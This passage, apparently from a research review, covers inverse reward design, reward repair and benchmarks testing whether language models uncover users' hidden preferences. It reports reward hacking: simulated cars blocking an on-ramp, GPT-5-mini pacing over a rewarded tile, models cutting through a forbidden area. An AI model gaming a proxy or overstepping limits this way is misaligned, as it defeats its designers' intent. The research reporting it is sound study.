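A finished reward function shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, but not how she ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first function penalises only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. The assistant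 has never wrongly picked an overnight flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she left out a penalty for them.

The active method breaks reward design into questions. Each question offers Alice a few reward functions, and she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. In the example, one function leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would rather have the $7 flight than either, but she has to choose between these two, and she picks the second function. If the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her.

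The system chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. If two candidate reward functions are equally likely, and Alice would choose option A with 95% probability under one and 5% under the other, her answer provides about 0.71 bits of information. If she would choose at random under both, her answer is just as unpredictable but provides no information about her reward. Several small questions can also reveal more in total than a single large one. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of five functions gives one of only five possible answers, while a series of pairwise questions can recover her whole ranking, which has 120 possible orders.

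Mindermann and colleagues tested this with a simulated designer on a choice among 100 flights and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best attainable reward, in environments the system had not seen. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets of functions gave lower regret than repeated rounds of ordinary inverse reward design. Large sets did better on the first question, before the system had found the best training behaviour. Choosing questions for how informative they would be worked substantially better than choosing them at random. A second format, in which Alice sets the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed, also worked well.

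The simulated designer chose her answers using the same formula and β (0.5) that the system used to interpret them, and she did not become less accurate when she had more options to compare, as real people may well do. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. It can uncover Alice's dislike of overnight flights because the training set contains some, but it would not have asked about lava, which was absent from training.

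### One environment at a time

Designers usually tune one reward function until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate function for each environment instead. The method treats each function as evidence about the true reward rather than averaging them, because their numbers may conflict. It calculates a likelihood for each function, as in inverse reward design, and multiplies the likelihoods together. A candidate true reward gets a high combined likelihood only if it gives a high value to the behaviour that each function produced in its own environment.

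Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online, who set reward weights with sliders. Thirty participants designed rewards for five grid maps, and another 60 did so for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. On average, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than designing one joint function, and planning with the result gave 69.8% less regret in unseen environments. Participants also rated the separate approach as much easier. Its advantage in regret remained when inverse reward design was applied to the joint function too, so dividing up the work itself helped reduce regret.

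Follow-up studies on the grid found smaller average reductions of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method did best when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five, the designer faces every trade-off at once, as in joint design, and with only two, the trade-offs are easy under either method. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

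These studies show that real people can supply the evidence the method needs, but they tested only part of the problem. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired route, which came from a hidden reward function, and asked them to reproduce it. Participants had to turn a visible goal into numbers, without having to decide what they wanted or notice that something was missing.

### When the right reward is not among the candidates

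All three methods can only find rewards in the set they consider. If we remove (−1, −10) from the worked example, the posterior for (−1, 0) rises to 0.95, and the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the subtler example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. A linear reward over those three numbers probably could not express Alice's preferences.

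Asking more questions doesn't help if the system's set of candidate rewards leaves out the true one. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a designer whose true reward depended on combinations of features. When the system assumed a simple linear reward, its uncertainty fell with more answers, but regret stayed high. When it considered rewards with hundreds of interaction terms, it could learn the true reward, even though the designer compared only linear functions. Falling uncertainty is therefore a poor sign of success unless there is independent reason to trust the candidate set.

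### When the proxy or the designer is wrong about training

The likelihood also assumes that the designer's function worked reasonably well in training and that the robot knows which environments she had in mind. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) study proxies that fail from the start. In one simulation, a proxy for good traffic flow rewards average speed, and the automated cars learn to block the on-ramp so nobody else can merge. Inverse reward design with a high β would take this as evidence that the designer wanted the ramp blocked.

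Their method keeps the proxy and learns an additive correction. It uses comparisons between behaviour produced by the current reward and behaviour from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. Suppose the proxy gives the blocked ramp 10 and ordinary driving 6, but the person prefers ordinary driving. Raising the 6 or lowering the 10 would fit this preference equally well. The method favours lowering the 10, because reward hacking usually comes from scores that are too high, and aims to preserve the scores of pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. In four simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gridworld, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the human model was again correct by construction. In the insulin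 task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse.

A designer can also misunderstand the environment. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state but is mistaken about which of two switches leads there. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works both in the designer's picture of the world and in the real one, which undermines the goal of inverse reward design. Their example depends on rewarding the press of a switch. If the supervisor could reward the safe state directly, the same function would be right under either belief. The problem is still real, because designers often reward steps they believe lead to the goal.

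Mechergui and Sreedharan's method infers which states the designer expected the robot to reach or avoid, and asks the designer about the ones it is unsure of. On five kinds of grid problem, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and violated none of the designer's expectations. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 on average. The comparison is not a fair test of the original inverse reward design, because the version tested used fixed rewards for the inferred states instead of a posterior and could not ask questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method also started with a correct account of the designer's mistaken beliefs, which a real system would have to learn.

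### When caution blocks useful action

A risk-averse robot avoids whatever it cannot evaluate, including things its designer would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In the case with four candidates, if Alice's true reward was (−1, +10), the robot missed a reward of 10 and lost 2 on the detour. The researchers expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

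Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the trade-off between caution and usefulness explicit. They assume that the true reward has a correlation r with the proxy across the situations that a reference policy meets, and they train an agent to do well under the worst reward that fits. This gives a guarantee:

true improvement over the reference ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

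G is the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from that policy. Rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. If r = 0.6, G = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the agent improves on the reference by at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If χ² is 2 instead, the lower bound falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the agent may be worse than the reference despite the same gain in proxy reward.

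The correlation does not constrain the true reward in states the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. As in the lava problem, the cautious answer is to avoid those states. One way to reduce the caution is to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This narrows the set of candidate rewards, which allows bolder action but makes a missing preference more dangerous. The version with this assumption did best when the worst case involved only the features in the proxy, but did worse when the true reward depended on features it had not considered.

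The robust agents had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method they built on, and competitive true rewards. The tests covered five environments, including a language-model task in which a small reward model supplied the proxy reward and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. There is still no principled way to choose r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values for each environment and selected ones ranging from 0.3 to 0.9.

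### Language models as writers and readers of objectives

Language models can propose candidate rewards that no engineer listed in advance. *GRACE*, by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to write reward functions as code and improves them by evolutionary search until they explain an expert's demonstrations. It learned accurate rewards for simulated robots, a gridworld and tasks on Android phones, and people can read and check the code. GRACE's evidence is demonstrations, whereas *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) starts from a programmer's task reward and has a language model write a further reward for the user's stated preferences. There is still reason to doubt the rewards either approach produces, because *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) finds that rewards written by language models are misspecified in characteristic ways. A system that treats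 such a reward as evidence would need to model those errors instead of a human designer's.

A capable model might also recognise a faulty reward without any explicit inference. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models from 2025 on small text gridworlds in which the visible reward is a proxy for a hidden true reward. They told the models nothing about the goal. In a boat race, one reasoning model worked out that it should complete laps and scored 48 on the hidden reward, close to the maximum. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single rewarded tile and scored 13. In another environment, all four models took a short cut through a forbidden area, and GPT-5-mini earned 28 on the visible reward but 13 on the hidden one. Some good scores were accidental. One model mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect, and so did not resist being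 switched off. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap between visible and hidden reward, since they settled on a habit that earned visible reward before they found the intended behaviour.

Typed requests have the same structure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's intent, including the alternatives they rejected without saying so, as the true reward. Inverse reward design suggests interpreting the prompt as wording that would have led to good results in the situations the user was thinking of. Alice's robot had her training maps, but a prompt comes with no record of those situations, so an assistant has to guess what they were or ask.

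## Tests with simulated users: can language models find hidden preferences?

When an assistant can't tell what a request leaves out, it can ask the user. Simulated users are the easiest way to measure how well it asks, because researchers write the hidden preferences themselves and can check which ones the assistant finds.

### A hidden profile, a terse user and a score

*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) uses ten existing sets of test questions, from competition mathematics to everyday social reasoning. It takes 100 problems from each set and pairs each problem with ten invented people, for a total of 10,000 scenarios. Language models invented the people, giving each an age, a job, a family and a personality, and then described how the person in each scenario would like the problem explained. Each preference has an attribute (such as the use of analogies), a value (such as "many")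 and a weight for how much it matters. The weights in each scenario add up to 1.

The assistant never sees the profile. It may take up to five turns, and the simulated user answers its questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. GPT-4.1 then scores the final answer from 1 to 5 on each attribute, and the weighted average of these scores is the answer's alignment score.

An alignment score of 3 means little by itself, since a generic answer may happen to suit the user. Each model therefore answers under three conditions. In the baseline condition it sees only the problem. In the discovery condition it has instructions to question the user first. In the full-profile condition it receives every preference in advance. The normalised score compares the three:

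normalised score = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (full profile − baseline)

A score of 0 means that asking questions led to an answer no better than a generic one, and 100 means that the answer was as good as one written after reading the profile. A negative score means that asking made the answer worse than the generic one.

One invented user, Le Thi Lan, is a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi who needs help with a percentage problem about students at a party. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked whether she wanted to go step by step. It then asked her to confirm two percentages that were already in the problem. Its final answer scored 2.56, its generic answer had scored 2.82, and its answer with the full profile scored 4.06:

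100 × (2.56 − 2.82) / (4.06 − 2.82) = −21

All three answers were correct. The generic answer was already step by step, so the first question did not help. After the two questions, the model wrote a shorter solution and left out the check at the end, which lost points on depth of explanation and three other heavily weighted attributes.

Lan's profile has 23 attributes, and none has a weight above 0.054. Five questions about one attribute each could cover at most 27% of the total weight, so a high score depends on guessing the rest. She prefers gardening analogies, a preference that the language model that wrote the profile presumably derived from her job and hobbies. Few real people would have 23 separate preferences about a percentage problem.

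### When asking made answers worse

Li and colleagues tested 21 models released up to mid-2025 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The normalised score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29%). They also describe this as 29% of attempts at personalisation, but each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower. Most of the negative scores were small, with 38 between 0 and −10. The highest score was 40, so no model closed half of the gap between a generic answer and one written with the full profile.

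Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved on its generic answers in all ten tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its own generic answers in five. The most extreme scores, such as −50 for OpenAI's o3 on a logic test, need some caution because the formula divides a model's gain or loss by the benefit of having the profile. If the profile raises a model's alignment score by only 0.2, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of −50.

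The models asked about 1.5 questions on average, although they had five turns. Those that asked more tended to align better, with a correlation of 0.445, and Li and colleagues conclude that better personalisation requires more questions. But the models chose how many questions to ask, so the correlation might only show that models that are good at this task also ask more. In a better test, Li and colleagues made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions. With more questions, alignment improved on social reasoning but got worse on mathematics and science.

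A model can fail because it does not find out what the user wants or because it cannot deliver it. The full-profile condition rules out the first reason, since the model is given the user's preferences. Li and colleagues used this condition to explain a loss of accuracy. Models solved 65.2% of the problems at baseline, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after questioning the user, so two thirds of the loss appeared without any conversation. The loss was largest on AIME, a mathematics competition, at 12.1%, while accuracy on one commonsense test rose by 5.4%.

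Li and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics teaches models a narrow set of solution methods, which don't work when a profile rules out, say, advanced calculus. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, since the last instruction in the published discovery transcript told the model that matching the user's preferences was its "primary goal".

### Shorter profiles and repeated attempts

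*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, also from October 2025, gave each simulated user only one to three preferences and allowed ten turns. In each turn, the assistant asked one question and then drafted an answer. The conversation ended in success if the judge found that a draft satisfied every preference. The paper reports overall success rates of 32% to 98%, but some combinations of model and topic fell below 32%. The table gives the range across the four models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small open models.

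| Topic of the user's question | Success with one preference | Success with three preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Restaurants while travelling | 77–90% | 20–67% |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

The topic mattered more than the model, and the order of the questions also mattered. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant style, then dietary restrictions, and found the preference on that third question. Qwen2.5-7B followed up the first reply with questions about Indian regions, regional dishes and festivals, and asked about dietary restrictions only on its fifth question. The two conversations also show a weakness in the simulation. The profile contained only the dislike of spicy food, so the simulated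 user made up the rest, saying it loved Indian, Italian and Chinese food in one conversation and was curious about Maharashtra in the other.

The most frequent errors came after the model had found a preference, when it lost track of the preference later in the conversation or applied it only partly in the answer. The task was much easier when users volunteered comments on drafts. When summarising patents, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 64% of the time with users who only answered questions and 100% of the time with users who could also criticise the draft. The paper treats users who only answer questions as the realistic case, but it is not unusual for people to criticise a draft.

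Stopping at the first success gives the assistant up to ten chances to get past a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts, independently each time, a model that never satisfies the user still has a 65% chance of success within ten turns. The judge here was GPT-4o, and three Claude models that checked its work found that it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations. The paper cites this figure to support the choice of GPT-4o, since the two alternatives scored 41% and 11%, but it still leaves about a quarter of the conversations in doubt.

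### How much a system can know before it asks

Preferences tend to be correlated, so a user's answer about one can also be evidence about others. Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. Among casual users, 90% like a conversational tone and 80% like stories. Among formal users, 20% like a conversational tone and 10% like stories. When a new user asks for a conversational tone, the chance that they are casual rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance that they like stories rises from 45% to 67%.

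*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Pep, a method built on this idea. Pep first uses other users' complete profiles to learn which preferences go together. With a new user, it picks the most informative questions, much as active inverse reward design does. It updates its beliefs after each answer and finally predicts the user's whole profile, including the parts it never asked about. GPT-4.1 then writes a response to fit the predicted profile.

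Pep was tested on four of the PrefDisco tasks. The figures below give each method's normalised score, which is the share of the full-profile gain it achieved, averaged over those tasks.

| Method | Questions asked | Share of the full-profile gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to ask good questions | 5 | 25% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
| Preferences of the average user | 0 | 75.5% |
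| Pep | 5 | 80.8% |

Bose and colleagues emphasise the comparison with reinforcement learning, which produced a model that had mostly learned a fixed list of questions. On the mathematics task, that model never changed its next question in response to an answer, whereas Pep did so 39% of the time. But the strongest alternative to Pep asked no questions and wrote for the average user. Pep's five questions raised the score by about 5 points over that method, roughly a fifth of the improvement still possible. Little of this gain came from choosing the questions carefully. In a separate test, well-chosen questions closed 24% of the remaining gap and random ones closed 21%.

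This affects how to read the PrefDisco results, because a generic answer written with no information about users is a weak alternative to asking. In many of the combinations where asking beat a generic answer, it might still have lost to a good guess about the typical user.

Pep also had advantages that a deployed assistant would lack. It picked its questions from a ready-made list of 20 to 30 attributes, and each answer gave the exact value in the profile. The same set of language models generated both the profiles it learned from and the ones it had to predict. These generated people are probably more stereotyped than real ones, which would make both the average and the connections between preferences unusually informative.

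### Learning from edits

An assistant can also learn from people's edits to its work, without asking them questions. In 2024 Gao and colleagues described a setting called PRELUDE, in which an assistant drafts summaries and emails, the user corrects them, and the assistant aims to need fewer corrections next time. Their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference that would explain an edit. It stores this description with the text the user was working on. When a new text arrives, it looks up the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier texts. If someone keeps cutting the greeting from emails to colleagues, CIPHER can infer that they want such emails to be brisk, without applying that preference to emails to their grandmother.

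CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than drafts from the methods Gao and colleagues compared it with, but the user was GPT-4, which corrected every draft according to a hidden preference. Real people let many flaws pass because fixing them isn't worth the trouble, and a flaw they leave in gives no evidence of what they prefer. An edit can also have several explanations. Someone may delete a paragraph because it is too long, because it is wrong, or because the intended reader already knows what it says.

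### Newer models, and users who cannot answer yet

Newer models have replaced all of those tested in 2025, but later benchmarks use different designs, so their scores don't show how much the newer models have improved on PrefDisco. The newer models still leave many preferences undiscovered. In *AcCoRD*, from August 2026, frontier models completed most tasks but satisfied all of the user's preferences less than 30% of the time. They did well when a request was merely vague, but worse when the user wanted something impossible and had to settle for a substitute, or formed a preference only after seeing an option. They sent fewer than two messages on average in the shopping tasks and fewer than four in the travel tasks, and prompting them to interact more made little difference.

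Language models may not get better at finding hidden preferences as their general abilities improve. *ProactBench* (May 2026) tested whether 16 models noticed things a user had left unsaid. On one of its three classes of cue, no model succeeded more than 37% of the time, and models' results on that class were only weakly related to their scores on standard reasoning and coding tests.

Most of these benchmarks assume that the user knows the answer to any question. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, drop that assumption and borrow a distinction from the economics of information. Buyers can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For others, such as the look of a neckline, they need to see examples. For a third group, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell, they need an explanation first. In their benchmark, CoShop,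 the simulated shopper can't express a preference about a feature until the agent has used the right approach for it. At the end, the agent recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far.

In the June 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start. After five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, which is a sensible strategy only when the user knows enough to answer them.

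Saracay and colleagues checked their assumptions about shoppers with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. This supports the claim that questions alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that participants already had these preferences. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, and some participants may have written one because the form asked for it.

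### How closely simulated users resemble people

How far these results carry over to real users depends on how well the simulation imitates them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with their real counterparts. The study brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and how they wanted AI to behave.

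Across the whole group, the simulation reproduced people's verdict on the four chatbots almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 and above. Its predictions about individuals were far worse:

| Source of the prediction | How often it matched the person's top-ranked chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
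| The person's own ratings in the same session | 68.8% |

Even when given the real conversations, the simulation achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over guessing. It also favoured whichever chatbot came first. When GPT-4o held its own conversations instead, it ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, whereas people's choices were close to even.

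The simulated users were easier to question than real people are. On ten-point scales, they scored 3.9 for disclosing things about themselves and 3.4 for flattery and agreement, compared with 2.5 and 1.2 for the real participants. They also resembled one another much more than the real participants did, which supports the suspicion that Pep's task was easier than it would be with real people. PrefDisco addresses the disclosure problem by instructing its simulated users to volunteer nothing, but the summarising experiment showed that results depend strongly on that choice.

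Simulation can therefore detect large differences between systems but not small ones. Kirk and colleagues found that people slightly preferred a chatbot trained on their own past ratings to one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. When GPT-4o ranked the same conversations, it reversed their order. This is a problem for elicitation research, which has to measure the benefit of knowing one person's preferences rather than everyone's.

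GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model with richer information might do better. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that the usual persona descriptions are too simple to predict much about a person's judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) replaces these descriptions with the person's earlier judgements and their reasons for them. Researchers can also study real people instead of simulated ones. *JARVIS-Bench* (November 2026) tests 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on daily records from 42 real people. In experiments such as GATE, language models interview people directly.

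### How far automated judges agree with people

The normalised score assumes that an answer written with the full profile is better for the user than a generic one. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested something close to this assumption. They extracted facts about users from real conversations and had three people choose the facts relevant to a new request. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote answers using those facts. The same three people compared each personalised answer with a generic one and rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better.

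Language models that judged the same answers all gave higher ratings than the people did. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings. The three people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with one another, so some of the models' weak agreement with them comes from real differences of opinion. Those differences cannot explain why every model gave higher ratings. If people see as little benefit in PrefDisco's full-profile answers, the denominator of its normalised score is close to zero and the score loses its meaning.

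Judges and people also disagreed about which facts matter. People considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given request, while the models chose 40% to 60%. One small model thought that a user's creativity should affect the answer to a simple factual question. PrefDisco used a language model to select the relevant attributes, which may be why Lan's profile is so long. Three graduate students checked the selection in 20 scenarios and reached only moderate agreement. They did not check the scores that GPT-4.1 gave to the answers.

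Other studies report much better agreement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of criteria. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of annotators 90% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and point out in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement can mislead. If 80% of facts are irrelevant, a judge that calls everything irrelevant is right 80% of the time without detecting any relevant ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by giving 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was still high in the first two studies, at 0.89 and 0.80, whereas Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.30 between models and people on relevance.

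The results probably differ because the judges had different tasks. In the first two studies, the judge and the annotators were given the same written criteria or profile and decided whether an answer fitted it. Zhang and colleagues asked which facts should matter and which answer was preferable. Language models seem good at checking an answer against a stated preference and much worse at deciding whether a person would welcome the result. PrefDisco's judge mostly checks answers against stated preferences, which is a reason to trust it, but the benchmark's conclusions about users depend on whether people would welcome the answers.

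Some judges also reward the appearance of personalisation. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user ("Given your interest in machine learning..."), while people showed little preference either way. GPT-5.4 did not have this bias, and GPT-4.1, the judge in PrefDisco, was not tested. GPT-4.1 gave top marks for analogies and reassurance to Lan's full-profile answer, which greeted her in Vietnamese and compared the students to flowers in a bouquet. We don't know whether a 70-year-old florist would have found that answer charming or patronising.

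The judge also scored Lan's case inconsistently. It gave the generic answer 1 out of 5 for both real-world connection and practical application, but gave the later answer 3 on each, although that answer was the same kind of plain algebra and made no new reference to her life. If the later answer had also received 1s, the normalised score would have been −35 instead of −21.

The human raters in these checks judged answers on behalf of somebody else, whereas people in *PRISM-X* judged answers meant for themselves. One of the four chatbots had a prompt describing the person it was talking to, and people picked its first answer in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model without the description. Much of the difference came from the prompted chatbot's shorter answers. The models were also small and open, and frontier models would probably handle such prompts better. Still,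 the result agrees with PrefDisco's most surprising finding, that an assistant can serve a user worse even when it has more information about them.

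## Experiments in which language models interview people

Unlike simulated users, who answer from a profile, real people have to put their preferences into words. They forget things, contradict themselves and fail to foresee awkward cases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn more from people by asking them questions, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

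GATE combines the strengths of two older methods, written prompts and active learning. People can say anything in a prompt, but they get no follow-up questions. In active learning, the system picks examples for a person to label, so it can focus on those where its predictions are uncertain, but the examples come from a fixed pool and a label reveals little about the person's reasons. With GATE, a language model writes new questions as the conversation goes on, and people can answer however they like.

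Li and colleagues want a method that predicts people's decisions accurately without exhausting them. They express this as a sum to minimise:

α × effort + β × mismatch

Effort might be the number of minutes spent or words typed. Mismatch is how far the system's predictions differ from the person's own decisions, and α and β set how much each term matters. Suppose α is 0.02 per minute, β is 1, and mismatch is the share of wrong predictions. A five-minute interview that leaves 20% of predictions wrong scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A ten-minute interview that leaves 17% wrong scores 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.37. Lower is better, so the extra five minutes aren't worth it. The experiment gave everyone up to five minutes, compared accuracy, and measured effort separately, rather than optimising this sum directly.

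### Three types of question

GATE uses GPT-4 as the interviewer. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, all the earlier questions and answers, and a short instruction to write the most informative next question, covering something new. It uses its own judgment to decide what would be informative, whereas active inverse reward design calculates how much each question would reveal. After the interview, GPT-4 reads the transcript and predicts how the person will decide new cases.

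Li and colleagues tested three kinds of interview. In one, GPT-4 invents an example for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In another, it asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health. In the third, it asks open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the person has and what makes them appealing. They also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or got sidetracked by the latest reply.

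Questions can add to what a person writes in a prompt. If Priya writes that she likes articles about science and cooking but not politics, her prompt doesn't settle whether she would read about a new tariff on olive oil. When asked yes or no whether she would read a political story about food, she replies that she would if it affected what she could buy, which resolves a conflict between two preferences she had stated. When asked an open-ended question about which article she last read to the end, she says it was about a lighthouse keeper and that she loves reading about people with unusual jobs, a preference she hadn't thought to mention. When GPT-4 generates an article with 20 quick dinner recipes, she rejects it as too basic, which narrows what she meant by cooking.

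### The preregistered experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people, mostly through the research platform Prolific. Each person did one task with one elicitation method, then judged test cases the system had not seen.

| Task | What participants judged | Test cases | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles | Whether they would like to read an article | 16 | 183 |
| Moral judgement | Whether stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable in a given situation | 28 | 121 |
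| Email addresses | Whether a string looks like a well-formed address | 54 | 84 |

In every task, one group wrote a prompt and three groups each answered a different type of question from GPT-4. The article task had two more groups, who labelled real news articles. One group's articles were chosen at random and the other's for variety. Each group had 19 to 31 people.

The main measure is p(correct), the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the answer the person gave. If GPT-4 puts the chance that Priya will want the olive oil article at 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 if she says yes and 0.2 if she says no. At each minute of the interview, Li and colleagues calculated the average gain in p(correct) over a prediction made with no information about the person. They then took the area under this curve, which is larger for methods that learn quickly. Suppose one method gains 0.10 in the first minute and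 then stops improving, while another gains 0.02 a minute for five minutes. Both end at 0.10, but the area is 0.45 for the first method and 0.25 for the second.

On this measure, open-ended questions did better than written prompts in the article and email tasks, and better than labelling real articles. In the email task, however, only the invented examples did significantly better than having no information about the person. In the moral task, open-ended questions only matched written prompts, possibly because people could already describe their views on stealing bread fairly well. Participants who wrote prompts rated how well they had covered their preferences, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after seeing the test cases. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles but only from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral judgements, so an interviewer probably had less to add in the moral task.

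Written prompts did worst in the email task, where GPT-4's predictions were slightly less accurate with them than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer could have caught this by showing the participant a ".edu" address.

### How robust the gains are

GATE beat written prompts less consistently than the headline result suggests. In the first version of the paper (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GATE did better in seven of ten comparisons on the area measure and in six of ten on p(correct) at the end of the interview. The 2025 version reports that differences in final p(correct) were not always significant. Much of GATE's advantage was therefore speed, which matters much less to someone setting up an assistant they will keep for years than to a busy user.

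A system's p(correct) can rise even if it learns nothing about which items a person prefers. Suppose someone likes 12 of the 16 articles, and the system has learned only that they like most articles. If it raises its prediction from 0.5 to 0.75 for every article, average p(correct) rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Li and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that the system gives a higher probability to an item the person accepted than to one they rejected. In this example, AUROC would stay at 0.5, the level of guessing, because the system gives every article the same probability. In the experiment, GATE's gains on AUROC were smaller and noisier, particularly for open-ended questions, though the general pattern was the same.

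Changing the model that made the predictions also affected the results. When GPT-4o read the same transcripts, open-ended questions still clearly beat written prompts and labelling on articles but fell behind on email. GPT-4o took careless answers more literally, and a model that reads transcripts better can still make worse predictions if it takes answers too literally. One participant said that an address need not contain a full stop after the @ sign, and then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 had predicted this correctly, but GPT-4o had predicted that they would reject the address.

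Mixtral, a small open model from the same period, performed about as well as GPT-4 overall as an interviewer, but it tended to fixate on one topic. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running could prepare people for emergencies.

The experiment also lacked a group that answered a fixed list of good questions. It shows that asking people questions can work better than having them write without any, but it doesn't show that the interviewer has to adapt to the answers.

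### Effort for the user

Participants generally rated answering GPT-4's questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and they rated yes-or-no questions and examples as the least demanding.

An assistant can save effort by asking only when it can't work out the answer. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to robots. In one example, a person shows a robot how to throw away a can in two different scenes and moves differently in one of them, for reasons the instruction doesn't explain. GPT-4 compares the scenes, lists possible hidden preferences, such as keeping away from electronics, and gives each a probability. The robot adopts an explanation if it has a probability of 90%, but asks the person if three explanations have about a third each. The method depends on GPT-4 being unsure when it ought to be, because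 the robot won't ask if GPT-4 is confident in a wrong guess.

People also seem willing to answer questions. In the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues surveyed participants about different ways an AI system could learn their preferences. Participants were more favourable towards methods that asked for judgements or stated preferences than towards methods that inferred preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how many questions people would tolerate every day.

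### CLIPR: turning a conversation into rules

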